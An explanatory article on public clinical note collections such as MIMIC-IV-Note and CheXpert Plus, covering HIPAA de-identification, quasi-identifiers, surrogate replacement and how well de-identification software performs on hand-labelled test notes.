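# Open clinical report databases for training medical AI: de-identification, licensing and the leakage of protected health information

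## Clinical report databases and what counts as identifying

A clinical report, or note, is free text that a clinician writes in the course of care, such as a discharge summary, a radiology report or a progress note. Hospitals and universities release large collections of these reports, which researchers and companies use to train and test language models. Before release, the institution removes names, dates and other identifying details, a process called de-identification. It then usually shares the collection under a licence or contract that limits what users may do with it. How well these measures protect patients is disputed, and depends partly on what counts as identifying.

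Reports differ in length and detail. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes the discharge summary as a long narrative covering the reason for admission, the course of the hospital stay and the instructions for afterwards. Radiology reports are shorter and more regular. A chest X-ray report typically gives the reason for the scan, any earlier scans used for comparison, the findings, and an "impression" that sums them up. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 194 tokens (words or pieces of words) per report at Stanford. Emergency notes can be much shorter, with a median of 14 words in the two Italian emergency departments studied in *eCREAM-MedCorpus* (Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026). Length affects privacy because a discharge summary may mention a job, a spouse, an accident and a rare disease on the same page, details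 that a 14-word triage note has little room for.

Hospitals also keep coded fields, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory values and prescriptions. These are easy to count and compare, but they omit much of what the clinician saw. One note in the Italian corpus describes a patient as alert, at times confused and currently fairly calm, while the matching field for level of consciousness contains only "A", for alert. Developers who want a model to summarise a hospital stay, or to fill in research forms from a doctor's notes, need the text itself. Developers of image models need it too. Chambon and colleagues paired each X-ray with its report so that models could learn to draft reports, and they used software to extract labels for 14 chest conditions from the same text.

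Medical literature is a poor substitute for clinical notes. When Labruna and colleagues compared their notes with a same-sized sample of Italian medical papers, drug leaflets and websites, distinct words made up 0.6% of all words in the notes and 2% in the sample. The notes repeat a small set of abbreviations and measurements, with "mg/dl" and "absolute value" among the most common terms, and training a model on journal prose would expose it to little of this language.

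Real notes are still scarce. *MOSAIC* (2025), a paper on classifying radiology reports, attributes the small number of public report collections to the risk of exposing patients or clinicians. Poorly organised records and slow ethics approval are also obstacles. Hospital systems exist to support care and administration, and *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved...*, an MIT article by Merchant, describes records scattered across systems that nobody had organised for reuse. The Italian team's wider European project applied to ethics committees at 26 hospitals. Seven had not approved the study when the team wrote, and some committees took more than a year to decide. Labruna and colleagues attribute the delay mostly to unfamiliarity with this kind of study, although the one Swiss committee refused on privacy grounds.

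### The main collections

The best-known notes come from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and are in a family of databases called MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). The hospital's review board waived informed consent for them. *The Word and the Way* (2026), a paper on German medical language models, reports that MIMIC-IV-Note holds discharge summaries and radiology reports from records spanning 2008 to 2019. *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) documents a companion database, MIMIC-CXR, which pairs chest X-rays with their reports. MIT, which maintains the databases, notes that users can join each MIMIC-IV note to the patient's coded record through shared patient and admission numbers. This makes the notes more useful for research, but it also gives anyone trying to identify a patient more information.

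Newer releases draw on more hospitals and on other suppliers. In *ReXGradient-160K*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) published chest X-ray reports from 79 US sites. Gradient Health, which makes health data available for commercial research, supplied the data, and two of its founders are among the paper's authors. The Italian corpus is the largest recent release in a language other than English. In *BRATECA (Brazilian Tertiary Care Dataset)*, Dias and Ulbrich (2022) had already shared a Portuguese collection of similar size.

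Other collections gather case reports that journals have already published instead of using hospital records. PMC-Patients does this for English. The European Clinical Case Corpus (E3C) covers five languages, and the Spanish corpus SPACCC holds 1,000 cases from the journal library SciELO, as *ClinText-SP and RigoBERTa Clinical* (2025) describes. The cases were written for the public, so they pose less of a privacy problem. They are also less valuable for training because, as Labruna and colleagues point out, such texts differ substantially from routine documentation.

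| Collection | Origin | Size | Years | Access | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-Note | One Boston hospital | 331,794 discharge summaries (145,915 patients); 2,321,355 radiology reports (237,427 patients) | 2008–2019 | Credentialed access | Johnson and colleagues |
| MIMIC-CXR | Same hospital | 227,835 chest X-ray reports (65,379 patients) | 2011–2016 | Credentialed access | Johnson and colleagues |
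| CheXpert Plus | Stanford | 187,711 chest X-ray reports (64,725 patients) | Released 2024 | Download from Stanford's data site | Chambon and colleagues |
| ReXGradient-160K | 79 sites in three US health systems | 160,000 chest X-ray reports (109,487 patients) | Released 2025 | Licence signed on Hugging Face | Zhang and colleagues |
| eCREAM-MedCorpus | Two Italian emergency departments | 4,260,251 notes | 2021–2023 | Hugging Face | Labruna and colleagues |
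| BRATECA | Ten Brazilian hospitals | Over 2.5 million notes | Nine months within 2020–2021 | Credentialed access and review of each study | Dias and Ulbrich |
| E3C | Journals and teaching material | Cases in five languages | Published texts | Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) | Labruna and colleagues |

Commercial collections are far larger than any of these. HealthVerity, a US data company, advertises a de-identified product built from over 2.5 billion notes, nearly 600 times as many as the Italian corpus.

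Databases described as "open" have different access rules. Anyone may download and reuse E3C. The MIMIC notes are hosted on PhysioNet, a platform that MIT researchers run with US government funding. PhysioNet makes most of its resources openly available, but it requires credentialed access for the MIMIC notes. Users must prove their identity, complete training in research with human data, and sign a data use agreement, a contract that limits use and sharing. For BRATECA, the contributors also review each proposed study. Staffing and politics can also affect access. In June 2026, PhysioNet warned applicants of significant delays after staff changes (*Latest News*, 2026). Since July 2025, it has blocked users in China, Russia and four other countries from certain datasets to comply with a US Justice Department rule on bulk personal data.

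### Protected health information and the two US routes

US law treats a clinical report very differently before and after de-identification. The Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts the use of protected health information (PHI). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines PHI as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person, or that someone could reasonably be expected to use to identify them. The rule applies when a healthcare provider, health plan, billing clearinghouse or one of their contractors holds the information.

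Information is PHI only if it both relates to health and identifies a person. A name and number in a phone book are not PHI, because nothing ties them to anyone's health. The average age of a health plan's members is not PHI either, because it doesn't identify any member. A laboratory report with a patient's name on it is PHI. Once an institution has properly de-identified the report, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts its use or disclosure, and HHS does not require the institution to make recipients sign an agreement. The agreements attached to the MIMIC notes are therefore an extra precaution. European law defines anonymous data differently.

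An institution can reach de-identified status by either of two routes. Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier, which the institution must remove for the patient and also for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. They fall into a few groups:

- Personal identity: names, full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints.
- Place: anything smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postal code) where the area sharing those digits has more than 20,000 people.
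- Time: every part of a date except the year, for dates tied to the patient, and any age over 89, which becomes "90 or older".
- Contact and online details: telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet protocol addresses.
- Issued numbers: social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers, together with vehicle and device identifiers.
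- Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The last item is a catch-all and probably the hardest to satisfy for free text. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as current president of the state university. That phrase identifies one person without a name, date or number, so software that looks for names and dates could easily miss it.

Safe Harbor also requires that the institution have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone, alone or in combination with other information. HHS gives the example of a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of babies at once. If the hospital knows that the press covered the birth, removing the listed identifiers is not enough. But HHS interprets actual knowledge narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. An institution that has read research on re-identification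 (working out whom a de-identified record describes) does not thereby have actual knowledge that its own recipients will try it. This interpretation keeps the rule simple to apply, but it also seems to limit the protection the condition can provide in a very large release, since a hospital that publishes 300,000 discharge summaries is unlikely to know what any particular one reveals.

HHS makes no distinction between coded fields and free text. A listed identifier must be removed wherever it appears if it is recognisable as one, which leaves room for judgement. In one HHS example, a new patient's notes contain only the phrase "Newark, NJ", with no explanation. It could be a home address, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident, so the hospital may leave it in. Clinicians' names may also stay, although institutions often remove them. HHS acknowledges that narratives about a patient's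 history and lifestyle can provide enough context to identify the patient.

Expert Determination, the other route, relies on an expert's assessment instead of a checklist. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document how they reached that conclusion. The expert has to consider who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain, so they might approve a file for release inside a locked research system but not on the open web. They might also keep exact dates that Safe Harbor would remove, or remove a rare diagnosis that it would leave in. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and recognises no particular qualification as making someone an expert, so the result depends heavily on the individual's judgement. Some experts put a time limit on their findings because the outside data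 keep changing.

HHS says that data de-identified by either route still carry a small risk. According to their documentation, both MIMIC collections follow Safe Harbor. Zhang and colleagues describe their process as fully HIPAA compliant but don't name a route. Dias and Ulbrich applied HIPAA standards to Brazilian records, which suggests that the American rule has become a working convention outside the United States.

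### Quasi-identifiers

Much of what Safe Harbor leaves in a report consists of quasi-identifiers, which are details such as age, neighbourhood or a rare diagnosis that identify nobody alone but can do so together. Combining them quickly reduces the number of people a report could describe. An area of 20,000 people is roughly the smallest for which Safe Harbor allows a three-digit ZIP code. If its residents were divided evenly between two sexes and across 80 birth years, 20,000 / (2 × 80) = 125 people would share any given sex and birth year.

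Adding the day and month of birth spreads each group of 125 over 365 days, which leaves about 0.34 people per combination on average. A given resident then has a chance of about e^(−0.34), or 71%, of being the only person in the area with their combination. Safe Harbor prevents this by removing the day and month, but it does not remove diagnoses. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, the expected number of cases in the group of 125 is 0.0125, so a patient who has it is almost certainly the only one there.

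Most three-digit ZIP areas have far more than 20,000 people, so few residents have a unique combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code. HHS cites an estimate of about 0.04% of the US population. With the full date of birth and a five-digit ZIP code, the share rises to more than half. Coarser details therefore make far fewer people unique, but these figures cover only three demographic facts, and a discharge summary may hold dozens of other facts about the same person.

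Some releases add quasi-identifiers. Chambon and colleagues published age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance type, body mass index, need for an interpreter and whether the patient had died, because researchers need such fields to check whether a model works equally well for different groups. Dias and Ulbrich instead withheld the exact nine-month period their notes cover.

Even when a patient's record is unique in a dataset, identifying the patient requires a source that links names to the same details, such as a voter register, and a way to match the two. A patient's sequence of blood pressure readings may be unique, but few people have another copy with a name on it. Sources with names also vary in cost. HHS notes that North Carolina's voter register was free, while Wisconsin's cost more than $15,000.

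It helps to distinguish three kinds of privacy failure. Direct identification happens when the cleaning misses an identifier, such as a surname in the middle of a paragraph, and a reader can identify the person from the report alone. Linkage is the matching just described, and it can succeed even when the cleaning has removed every item on the Safe Harbor list. The name can come from a newspaper story about an accident or a colleague's memory of when someone was off sick.

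Inference means learning a sensitive fact about someone without necessarily finding their record. HHS illustrates a common safeguard, k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. In its example with k = 2, two patients appear only as "under 30" in the same broad ZIP area, one with diabetes and the other with influenza. Anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of the two cannot tell which record is the neighbour's. But if both patients had diabetes, the neighbour's diagnosis would be clear, even though the records would still satisfy k = 2. Free text also allows inference, because a medicine or a referral can point to a condition that the report never names.

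### Where information can leak

Patient information can leak through the released text, the actions of people who use it, or models trained on it. Assessing each risk takes different evidence, and a database can protect well against one and poorly against another.

Leakage from the text depends on what de-identification missed and how many quasi-identifiers remain. It is also hard to undo, because if someone finds a surname in a published note, the custodian can correct the master file, but thousands of users may already have copies.

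Users can forward files to colleagues who have not signed a data use agreement, try to identify patients, or paste notes into an online chatbot. The last has become a practical worry because machine learning and AI researchers now dominate PhysioNet's user community, according to Merchant's interview with Thomas Heldt of MIT. In September 2025 PhysioNet reminded users that its agreement forbids sending credentialed data to third parties, including through the APIs of online models. It recommended running models locally and set conditions for using cloud services, chiefly that the provider retain none of the data. It added that it cannot verify what outside providers do.

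Some researchers do take care. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), which built on MIMIC-CXR, describes running one commercial model through a HIPAA-compliant service, withdrawing data retention rights for two others and keeping a fourth on the researchers' own machines. An outsider would have trouble checking this account. The harm from a careless upload also depends on how thoroughly the note was de-identified, because a note with nothing identifying left in it exposes little wherever it ends up.

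The newest of the three concerns is that a language model can memorise parts of its training data and later reproduce them. That data may include text derived from the original reports. *The Word and the Way*, for example, used language models to translate more than 330,000 MIMIC discharge summaries into German, and then trained a German medical model on the result. Under PhysioNet's guidelines of April 2024, users should treat any dataset or model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information, and share it only on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original data. A model trained only on de-identified text cannot recall a name that was removed from it. But if its developers publish the model without those controls, people who never signed the agreement could gain access to any identifying details that de-identification missed.

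## How identifiers are found and replaced in a report

In a table of patients, surnames are in one column, which a hospital can delete. In a clinical report, a surname can appear anywhere and in any spelling. This invented discharge summary contains most of the usual problems:

> Mr. Martin Graves (48219736), aged 67, came to Harbor General Hospital on 03/14/2023 with palpitations. His daughter Joy said they began when he retired as the town's last ferry captain. Tests ruled out Graves' disease, and Dr. Chen stopped his decongestant. Garves went home from Lantern on 03/19/2023 and can reach HGH cardiology on 4417.

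The eight-digit number is the patient's medical record number, Lantern is a ward, HGH is short for the hospital, and 4417 is a pager.

Mr. Graves shares his name with a thyroid disease, and the last sentence misspells the name. Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, found 16,095 names in US census and Social Security lists that are also medical terms or common English words. "Joy" is also a common word, and because she is a relative, her name may not be in the patient's record. HGH can also mean human growth hormone. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, give "TCH", for Texas Children's Hospital, as a real example of local shorthand.

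The ferry captain is harder still, because the phrase contains no name or number, yet many people in the town would know who he is. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, mention "governor's wife" and unusual accidents as similar cases, which their software leaves for a person to remove.

### Finding the identifiers

The oldest tools still in use rely on word lists and patterns. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) describes deid, a program written for an earlier version of MIMIC. It splits a note into words and compares each one with lists of personal names, places and hospitals. If a name is also an English or medical word, deid removes it only when the context suggests a person, for example after "Mr." or "daughter". For numbers, it checks the format and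 the words nearby, so digits that look like a telephone number can stay if they follow "tidal volume", a breathing measurement. It then searches the note again for every name it has found, because a nurse may write "son Tom" once and only "Tom" after that.

Applied to the example, these rules would produce something like the following, although the exact result would depend on the hospital's own lists:

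> Mr. [Name] (48219736), aged 67, came to [Hospital] on [Date] with palpitations. His daughter [Name] said they began when he retired as the town's last ferry captain. Tests ruled out [Name]' disease, and Dr. [Name] stopped his decongestant. Garves went home from Lantern on [Date] and can reach HGH cardiology on 4417.

The program used the titles and the word "daughter" to find three people, but its second search also removed the name of the disease. It left "Garves" in because that word is on no list and follows no title. Neamatullah and colleagues tried adding a spell-checker, but it found few extra names and caused many more false removals. The program also left in the two remaining numbers because nothing nearby shows what they are.

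Philter, which Norgeot and colleagues built at the University of California, San Francisco, instead keeps only words that it has classed as safe. They reasoned that ordinary words vary less between hospitals than identifiers do. Philter first applies 133 patterns for safe phrases and 171 for identifiers such as email addresses. Grammar software then distinguishes the adjective in "White fluid" from the surname in "Patient John White", and lists of names pick out the proper nouns. Philter overwrites any word still unclassified with asterisks unless it appears on a list of about 195,000 medical and common words.

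In the example, this would catch "Garves" and probably 4417. It could miss "Lantern" and "HGH" because they are legitimate words elsewhere. It would also delete a new drug name that nobody had added to the list.

Another approach is to look up what the hospital already knows about the patient. A review, *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, describes an early commercial tool called De-ID that took the patient's name from the report header and searched the body for it. Stanford's TiDE uses a supplied list of each patient's real identifiers. It combines this with patterns and a trained name recogniser, as *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020) explains. Lookup settles the record number in the example, because the software no longer needs a label to recognise it:

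> Mr. [Name] ([Record number]), aged 67, came to [Hospital] on [Date] with palpitations.

Looking up names in patient records misses misspellings such as "Garves", and it finds a relative such as Joy only if the record lists her as next of kin. When Norgeot and colleagues checked their own hospital's patient lists, they matched only 80% of the names in the notes. Some of the unmatched names were misspelled or belonged to relatives. The lists also included drug names entered as patients, and the team left lookup out of Philter, their de-identification software.

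Trained models learn from labelled examples. People mark the identifiers in a large set of reports, and the model learns to give each word a category, such as patient, date, hospital or none. Prakash, Attias and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training and Benchmarking*, started from a model trained on biomedical text and gave identifiers three times the weight of other words during training, so that missing one cost more. Such a model uses the surrounding words, which helps it distinguish a person who "went home" from a disease that tests "ruled out". It would probably find the misspelled name:

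> [Patient] went home from Lantern on [Date] and can reach HGH cardiology on 4417.

A trained model can find only the categories that its developers labelled. In *TIDE 2.0*, Posada, Datta and Desai (2026) compared their new Stanford software with two earlier models, which missed every age, location and web address because they had no labels for them. Models also learn local names and formats. The *TIDE 2.0* recogniser missed more hospital names, telephone numbers and record numbers in notes from another institution, and Posada and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar names and formats caused this. "HGH", "Lantern" and a four-digit pager number would be difficult for the same reason.

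General-purpose language models can take instructions in plain words. Palacios and colleagues asked eight of them to return each note unchanged except for a typed placeholder, such as [NAME], in place of every identifier. A prompt that listed only the HIPAA categories left many local abbreviations and building names in the text. The team then named those categories in the prompt, along with pager numbers and staff names next to credentials. With one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, this recovered 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed. The longer prompt also made the models remove harmless clinical text, so a further version added pairs of wrong and right answers. A prompt that explained Harbor General's shorthand would probably finish the last sentence:

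> [Patient] went home from [Ward] on [Date] and can reach [Hospital] cardiology on [Pager].

A model asked to rewrite a whole note could change a dose or stop halfway. One of the eight models cut off so many notes that it found fewer identifiers than TiDE. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) avoids these problems by asking the model only for a list of identifiers. Ordinary software then searches the original note for each listed item and discards any that the model invented or reworded. If any part of the system fails, it returns no note.

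Burkin runs the language model alongside patterns and a trained model, and removes whatever any of them flags. The language model found most of the identifiers, and the trained model added place names. When asked to check its own list, the language model discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers. Removing everything that any detector flags catches more identifiers, but it also adds together the detectors' false positives. In the example, Burkin would still remove "Graves" from "Graves' disease" because the patterns had flagged it, even if both models had recognised the disease.

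Many hospitals cannot send identified notes to an outside company without a special contract. Burkin's model runs on a single workstation, so a hospital can use it without sending notes out. Posada and colleagues had a Google model label about 13,000 notes under such a contract, then trained a much smaller model to imitate it inside the hospital.

None of these methods reliably removes the mention of the ferry captain. One set of test notes that Posada and colleagues used labels professions, but they left those labels out of the scoring because Safe Harbor does not list occupation as an identifier. A tool could therefore get a perfect score and still leave in the captain's occupation, even though he can be identified from his job alone, like the university president in HHS's example.

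### What goes in the gap

Once software has found an identifier, it has to put something in its place. MIMIC-IV-Note uses exactly three underscores for everything, dates included. The last sentence of the example would become:

> ___ went home from ___ on ___ and can reach ___ cardiology on ___.

MIMIC's blanks reveal very little, but they also remove the length of the stay and make it hard to tell a person from a ward. When Burkin filled them with invented details to make a test set, rules based on the surrounding words could not classify 41% of the blanks. He read a random sample of 100 of these, found that every one stood for a name, and filled the rest with names. Philter replaces identifiers with asterisks, character for character, so "John Smith" becomes four asterisks and then five. This keeps the layout intact but reveals the length of each name.

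Typed placeholders such as [Patient] and [Date] keep a report readable and its sentences grammatical. A tool can also give each person a consistent tag, as De-ID did, so readers can follow the same doctor through a report. But text full of tags does not look like the notes a hospital will later feed to a model, and Osborne and colleagues suggest this could make training harder.

Surrogates, which are realistic false values, solve that problem. Here is the example with every flagged identifier replaced:

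> Mr. Peter Lowell (73064418), aged 67, came to Elm Park Hospital on 04/02/2023 with palpitations. His daughter Ruth said they began when he retired as the town's last ferry captain. Tests ruled out Lowell' disease, and Dr. Ortiz stopped his decongestant. Hobson went home from Cedar on 04/07/2023 and can reach Northgate cardiology on 6250.

The note reads naturally, but its errors are harder to see. A placeholder would have shown that the disease's name was missing. Instead, the note rules out a disease that doesn't exist, and nothing in the text would indicate the error to a model trained on it. The misspelling also makes one patient look like two, because the software treated "Garves" and "Graves" as different names.

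Whether surrogates should be consistent depends on how researchers will use the notes. If software picks a new name at every mention, nobody can follow a patient from one report to the next. Traditionally, a table links each real name to its surrogate, but someone could steal that list of identities. Posada and colleagues avoid the table by using software that calculates each surrogate from the original value and a secret key, so the same name always gives the same result. Surrogate record numbers keep the length and format of the originals.

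If Stanford issues another release under a new key, nobody can link its surrogates to those in the first. But changing the key does not protect copies already in circulation, because anyone who obtained the old key could work out the surrogate for "Martin Graves" and search the old release for it. Different people can also end up with the same surrogate, which wouldn't expose anyone but could merge two patients' histories. Among all numbers of three to five digits, more than a third shared a surrogate with another number.

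Dates need different treatment, because researchers care about the time between events. The usual method is to add the same number of days, k, to every date in one patient's record. The interval between any two dates a and b is then unchanged:

(b + k) − (a + k) = b − a

In the example, k is 19, so a stay from 14 to 19 March becomes one from 2 to 7 April and still lasts five days. *TIDE 2.0* shifts each patient's dates by between 3 and 180 days in either direction, which can move a winter admission into summer. The shifts in deid keep the day of the week and the season, so that phrases such as "last winter" still make sense.

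Anyone who knows one true date in a record can work out all the others. A neighbour who remembers that Mr. Graves went into hospital on 14 March can subtract that date from the shifted one, find that k is 19, and correct every other date in his record. A mention of Christmas dinner could also reveal the shift. Neamatullah and colleagues had deid remove the names of holidays because they can reveal when something happened.

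### Hiding in plain sight

Surrogates also disguise the identifiers that software misses, which developers call "hiding in plain sight". Suppose a set of notes mentions ten different patients once each, and the software finds nine of the names. If it blanks those nine, the remaining name is obviously real. If it replaces them with surrogates, a reader sees ten plausible names, each with a 10% chance of being real.

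More generally, if the software misses a share m of N names and replaces the rest with invented ones, mN of the N names in the text are real. A randomly chosen name is therefore real with probability mN / N = m. Better detection makes the real names harder to pick out, since at a miss rate of 1% only one visible name in a hundred is real. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* argues that this also gives the institution plausible deniability about any particular record.

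Even with surrogates, though, missing 1% of 100,000 names leaves 1,000 real names in the file. Surrogates work best against someone who is browsing and doesn't know whom to look for. A person searching for "Martin Graves" might find the name and check it against the ferry captain, and then 99 false names elsewhere would offer little protection.

The calculation also assumes that real names and surrogates look alike. According to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*, TiDE took gender but not ethnicity into account when choosing names. If the surrogates came mostly from one community, a real name that was missed might stand out if it came from another.

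Repetition causes a more serious problem. Suppose a note mentions a patient called Sandy ten times, and the software changes nine of them to "Sara". The tenth mention is still "Sandy", and a reader can easily guess which name is real. Osborne and colleagues point out that one miss is enough to undo the disguise when surrogates are consistent. If the software misses each identifier independently with probability m, the chance of at least one miss among n of them is:

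1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

In a collection of notes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the median document contained 224 identifiers that could each reveal the patient on their own, such as a name or record number. Even if software missed only one in a thousand of these, about 20% of documents of that size would contain a real identifier. For the MIMIC discharge summaries in the same study, which had a median of five such identifiers, the figure would be about 0.5%.

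Their solution is to make the surrogates inconsistent on purpose. At each mention, the software keeps the previous false name half the time and otherwise picks a new one. In their example, six mentions of Sandy become Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria and Maria. If the software missed the real name once or twice, it would look like another surrogate, because surrogates can also appear once or several times. However, readers can no longer tell who is who. This might not matter for a model that learns to extract drug names, but it would matter a great deal for one that has to separate the patient's illnesses from the daughter's.

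Stanford did not treat surrogates as a complete solution. In its *Tide 2.0 Alpha Release*, it classed the output of its earlier software as high risk because a small amount of PHI might remain.

### Cleaning MIMIC-IV-Note and CheXpert Plus

The two collections use different styles of replacement. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) includes annotated reports from both hospitals. The Boston reports contain three underscores wherever there was PHI, and the Stanford reports contain false details instead.

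For MIMIC-IV-Note, Johnson and colleagues ran custom rules and a neural network over the notes and removed everything either one flagged. They cite an earlier test in which the method found 99.9% of identifiers in radiology reports. For discharge summaries, they report only a manual review, which found no protected health information.

That result is reassuring, but its strength depends on how many summaries the reviewers read, which the documentation does not give. A common rule of thumb is that if a random sample of n items contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the reviewers had read 1,000 summaries, up to 0.3% of the collection, or roughly 1,000 of its 331,794 summaries, could still contain PHI. Any name left in those summaries would be easy to recognise because the collection replaces identifiers with blanks.

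For CheXpert Plus, Chambon and colleagues relied much more on people. The work took a year and involved 25 to 30 annotators. A trained model first replaced the identifiers it found with surrogates. Annotators then read every report with the surrogates highlighted and looked for identifiers the model had missed, including the ends of names it had only partly caught. The team replaced these too. Finally, a radiologist reviewed a list that paired each original identifier with its replacement.

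The annotators found that the model had completely missed 23 of 853,878 identifiers and partly missed another 841. The paper gives the second figure as 0.01%, but the counts give about 0.1%. Either rate is low, but neither is a good measure of how well the model finds names, because 63% of the identifiers are dates, which are comparatively easy to find. The paper's table lists 10,324 patient names and the same number of telephone numbers. The figure for names appears to be a copying error, since subtracting the other categories from the total leaves only 117. The paper does not break the misses down by type, but if all 23 complete misses had been patient names, the model would have missed about a fifth of the 117.

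The annotators corrected those errors before release, so the remaining risk comes from identifiers that both they and the model missed. In tests on nursing notes, Neamatullah and colleagues found that a clinician working alone caught 81% of identifiers on average. The Stanford annotators probably had an easier task, because nursing notes are often ungrammatical and misspelled, and a model had already found most of the identifiers in the X-ray reports. The radiologist's final check could confirm that the replacements on the list contained no real details, but it could not catch the missed identifiers, because they would not be on the list.

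Neither team's account of the cleaning explains how a user should report an identifier found after release, or how the hospital would remove it from copies already downloaded. The release notes for MIMIC-IV-Note record no corrections to the text, and version 2.2, from January 2023, changed only the project's metadata. The style of replacement also affects how easily users can recognize a missed identifier. A user who finds a surname among MIMIC's underscores can see at once that it is an error, but a user who finds a name in CheXpert Plus cannot tell whether it is real or a replacement, and the hospital would have to check it against the original report.

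## Tests of de-identification software against hand-labelled notes

Most published evidence on de-identification software comes from tests on notes in which people have marked every identifier. Researchers count how many of these identifiers the software finds, using the human annotations as the gold standard.

Recall is the share of marked identifiers that the software removes, and precision is the share of its removals that the annotators had marked. Suppose annotators mark 1,000 identifiers, and the software removes 1,200 items, 980 of them on the annotators' list. Its recall is 98% and its precision about 82%. Developers often combine recall (R) and precision (P) into an F1 score:

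F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In this example F1 is 0.89. Recall matters most for privacy, because a missed surname can expose a patient, while a needless removal only loses some text. F1 weights the two errors equally, so a tool's F1 can rise even as the tool misses more identifiers.

Even at 99% recall, software that processes a million identifiers leaves 10,000 of them in the text. CheXpert Plus alone contained more than 850,000 identifiers.

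Some studies instead report accuracy, the share of all words that the software classified correctly. This is close to useless here, because most words in a note don't identify anyone. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) at the University of Alberta tested software on 2,000 MIMIC discharge summaries in which identifiers made up less than 5% of the text. A program that removed nothing would have been more than 95% accurate. The paper also cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 reached 99% accuracy but only 83% recall.

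Researchers also disagree about what counts as finding an identifier. Burkin counted one as found if the software flagged any part of it. By that rule, Philter found 99.4% of the identifiers in a set of discharge summaries, but it flagged only 83.3% of the characters in those identifiers. Scores from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

### High overall scores and missed names

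Some of the best published results come from radiology. Prakash and colleagues, who included researchers at Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), tested their trained model on reports from both universities. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on the Stanford reports and 0.973 on 1,023 Penn reports hand-labelled by radiologists.

Those averages depend heavily on identifiers that are easy to find. Dates and identification numbers made up 89% of the identifying tokens in the Stanford test, while patient names accounted for 106 of 854,189. The model's overall recall rounded to 100%, but it found only 79% of the patient-name tokens, missing about 22. An earlier version had found 82%, though with so few names in the test, the difference could easily be chance. The new model's F1 for patient names still rose from 0.31 to 0.83, because it removed far fewer ordinary words by mistake rather than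 because it protected patients better.

The same team compared its model with commercial services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The services scored between 0.632 and 0.754, against 0.960 for the team's model. To avoid sending real identifiers to the companies, the researchers first ran their own model over the Penn reports and replaced everything it found with surrogates, which they used as the correct answers. A commercial service therefore lost points for a false removal if it found an identifier that the Stanford model had missed. Given the model's recall on the original reports, about 166 of the 6,386 identifying tokens would also have stayed in the text sent to the companies.

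Different labels probably lowered the commercial scores too. Google and Amazon each have a single category for people's names, whereas the test had separate ones for patients and staff. A service could remove a doctor's name and still get the category wrong. The comparison suggests that general commercial tools do worse on radiology reports, but its estimate of the gap is unreliable.

### From one hospital to another

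In *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023) ran six de-identification models and programs on six collections of clinical notes, including radiology reports from their own hospitals in Toronto and Hamilton, Ontario. Every tool scored below its developers' published figures. The table gives the share of names that four of the tools found. i2b2 2014 is a set of records from a 2014 research competition, with surrogates in place of the real identifiers.

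| Tool | Notes behind its development | i2b2 2014 | Boston nursing notes | Toronto radiology | Hamilton radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained model) | i2b2 2014 | 72% | 39% | 14% | 63% |
| Philter (rules and lists) | i2b2 2014 | 90% | 68% | 56% | 74% |
| PyDeID (rules and lists) | Boston hospital notes | 94% | 97% | 57% | 93% |
| deid (rules and lists) | Boston nursing notes | 81% | 97% | 50% | 68% |

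The trained model found 39% of the names in the Boston nursing notes, while two dictionary tools found 97%. Moore and colleagues suggest that the model had learned where to expect names. In its training records, most names appear at the top, near the record number, but nurses write them anywhere. The dictionary tools had an advantage in Boston because their developers had worked with notes from the same hospital. In Toronto, they found about half the names, and the trained model found 14%.

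Part of the gap between published and repeated scores comes from different definitions of what the software should find. When Norgeot and colleagues tested Philter, they dropped the labels for professions, countries, hospital abbreviations, ages under 90 and years given on their own. Moore and colleagues kept these labels, so Philter had more to find. The test data can also be misleading. A competition set from 2006 contains deliberately odd substitute names such as "Bell Nexbeathefarst", and no tool found more than 63% of the names in it.

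Detection of hospital names transfers especially badly between sets of notes. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) released SHIELD, a test set of 1,381 Stanford notes with 10,229 marked identifiers. They chose the notes to cover a wide range of patients and document types. A small model they trained on other Stanford notes found 79% of the hospital names in SHIELD but only 39% of those in i2b2 2014. Its recall for patient names fell less, from 88% to 79%. Large language models did better on SHIELD overall, and the best had an average recall of 90% across nine categories, but none found more than 66% of locations.

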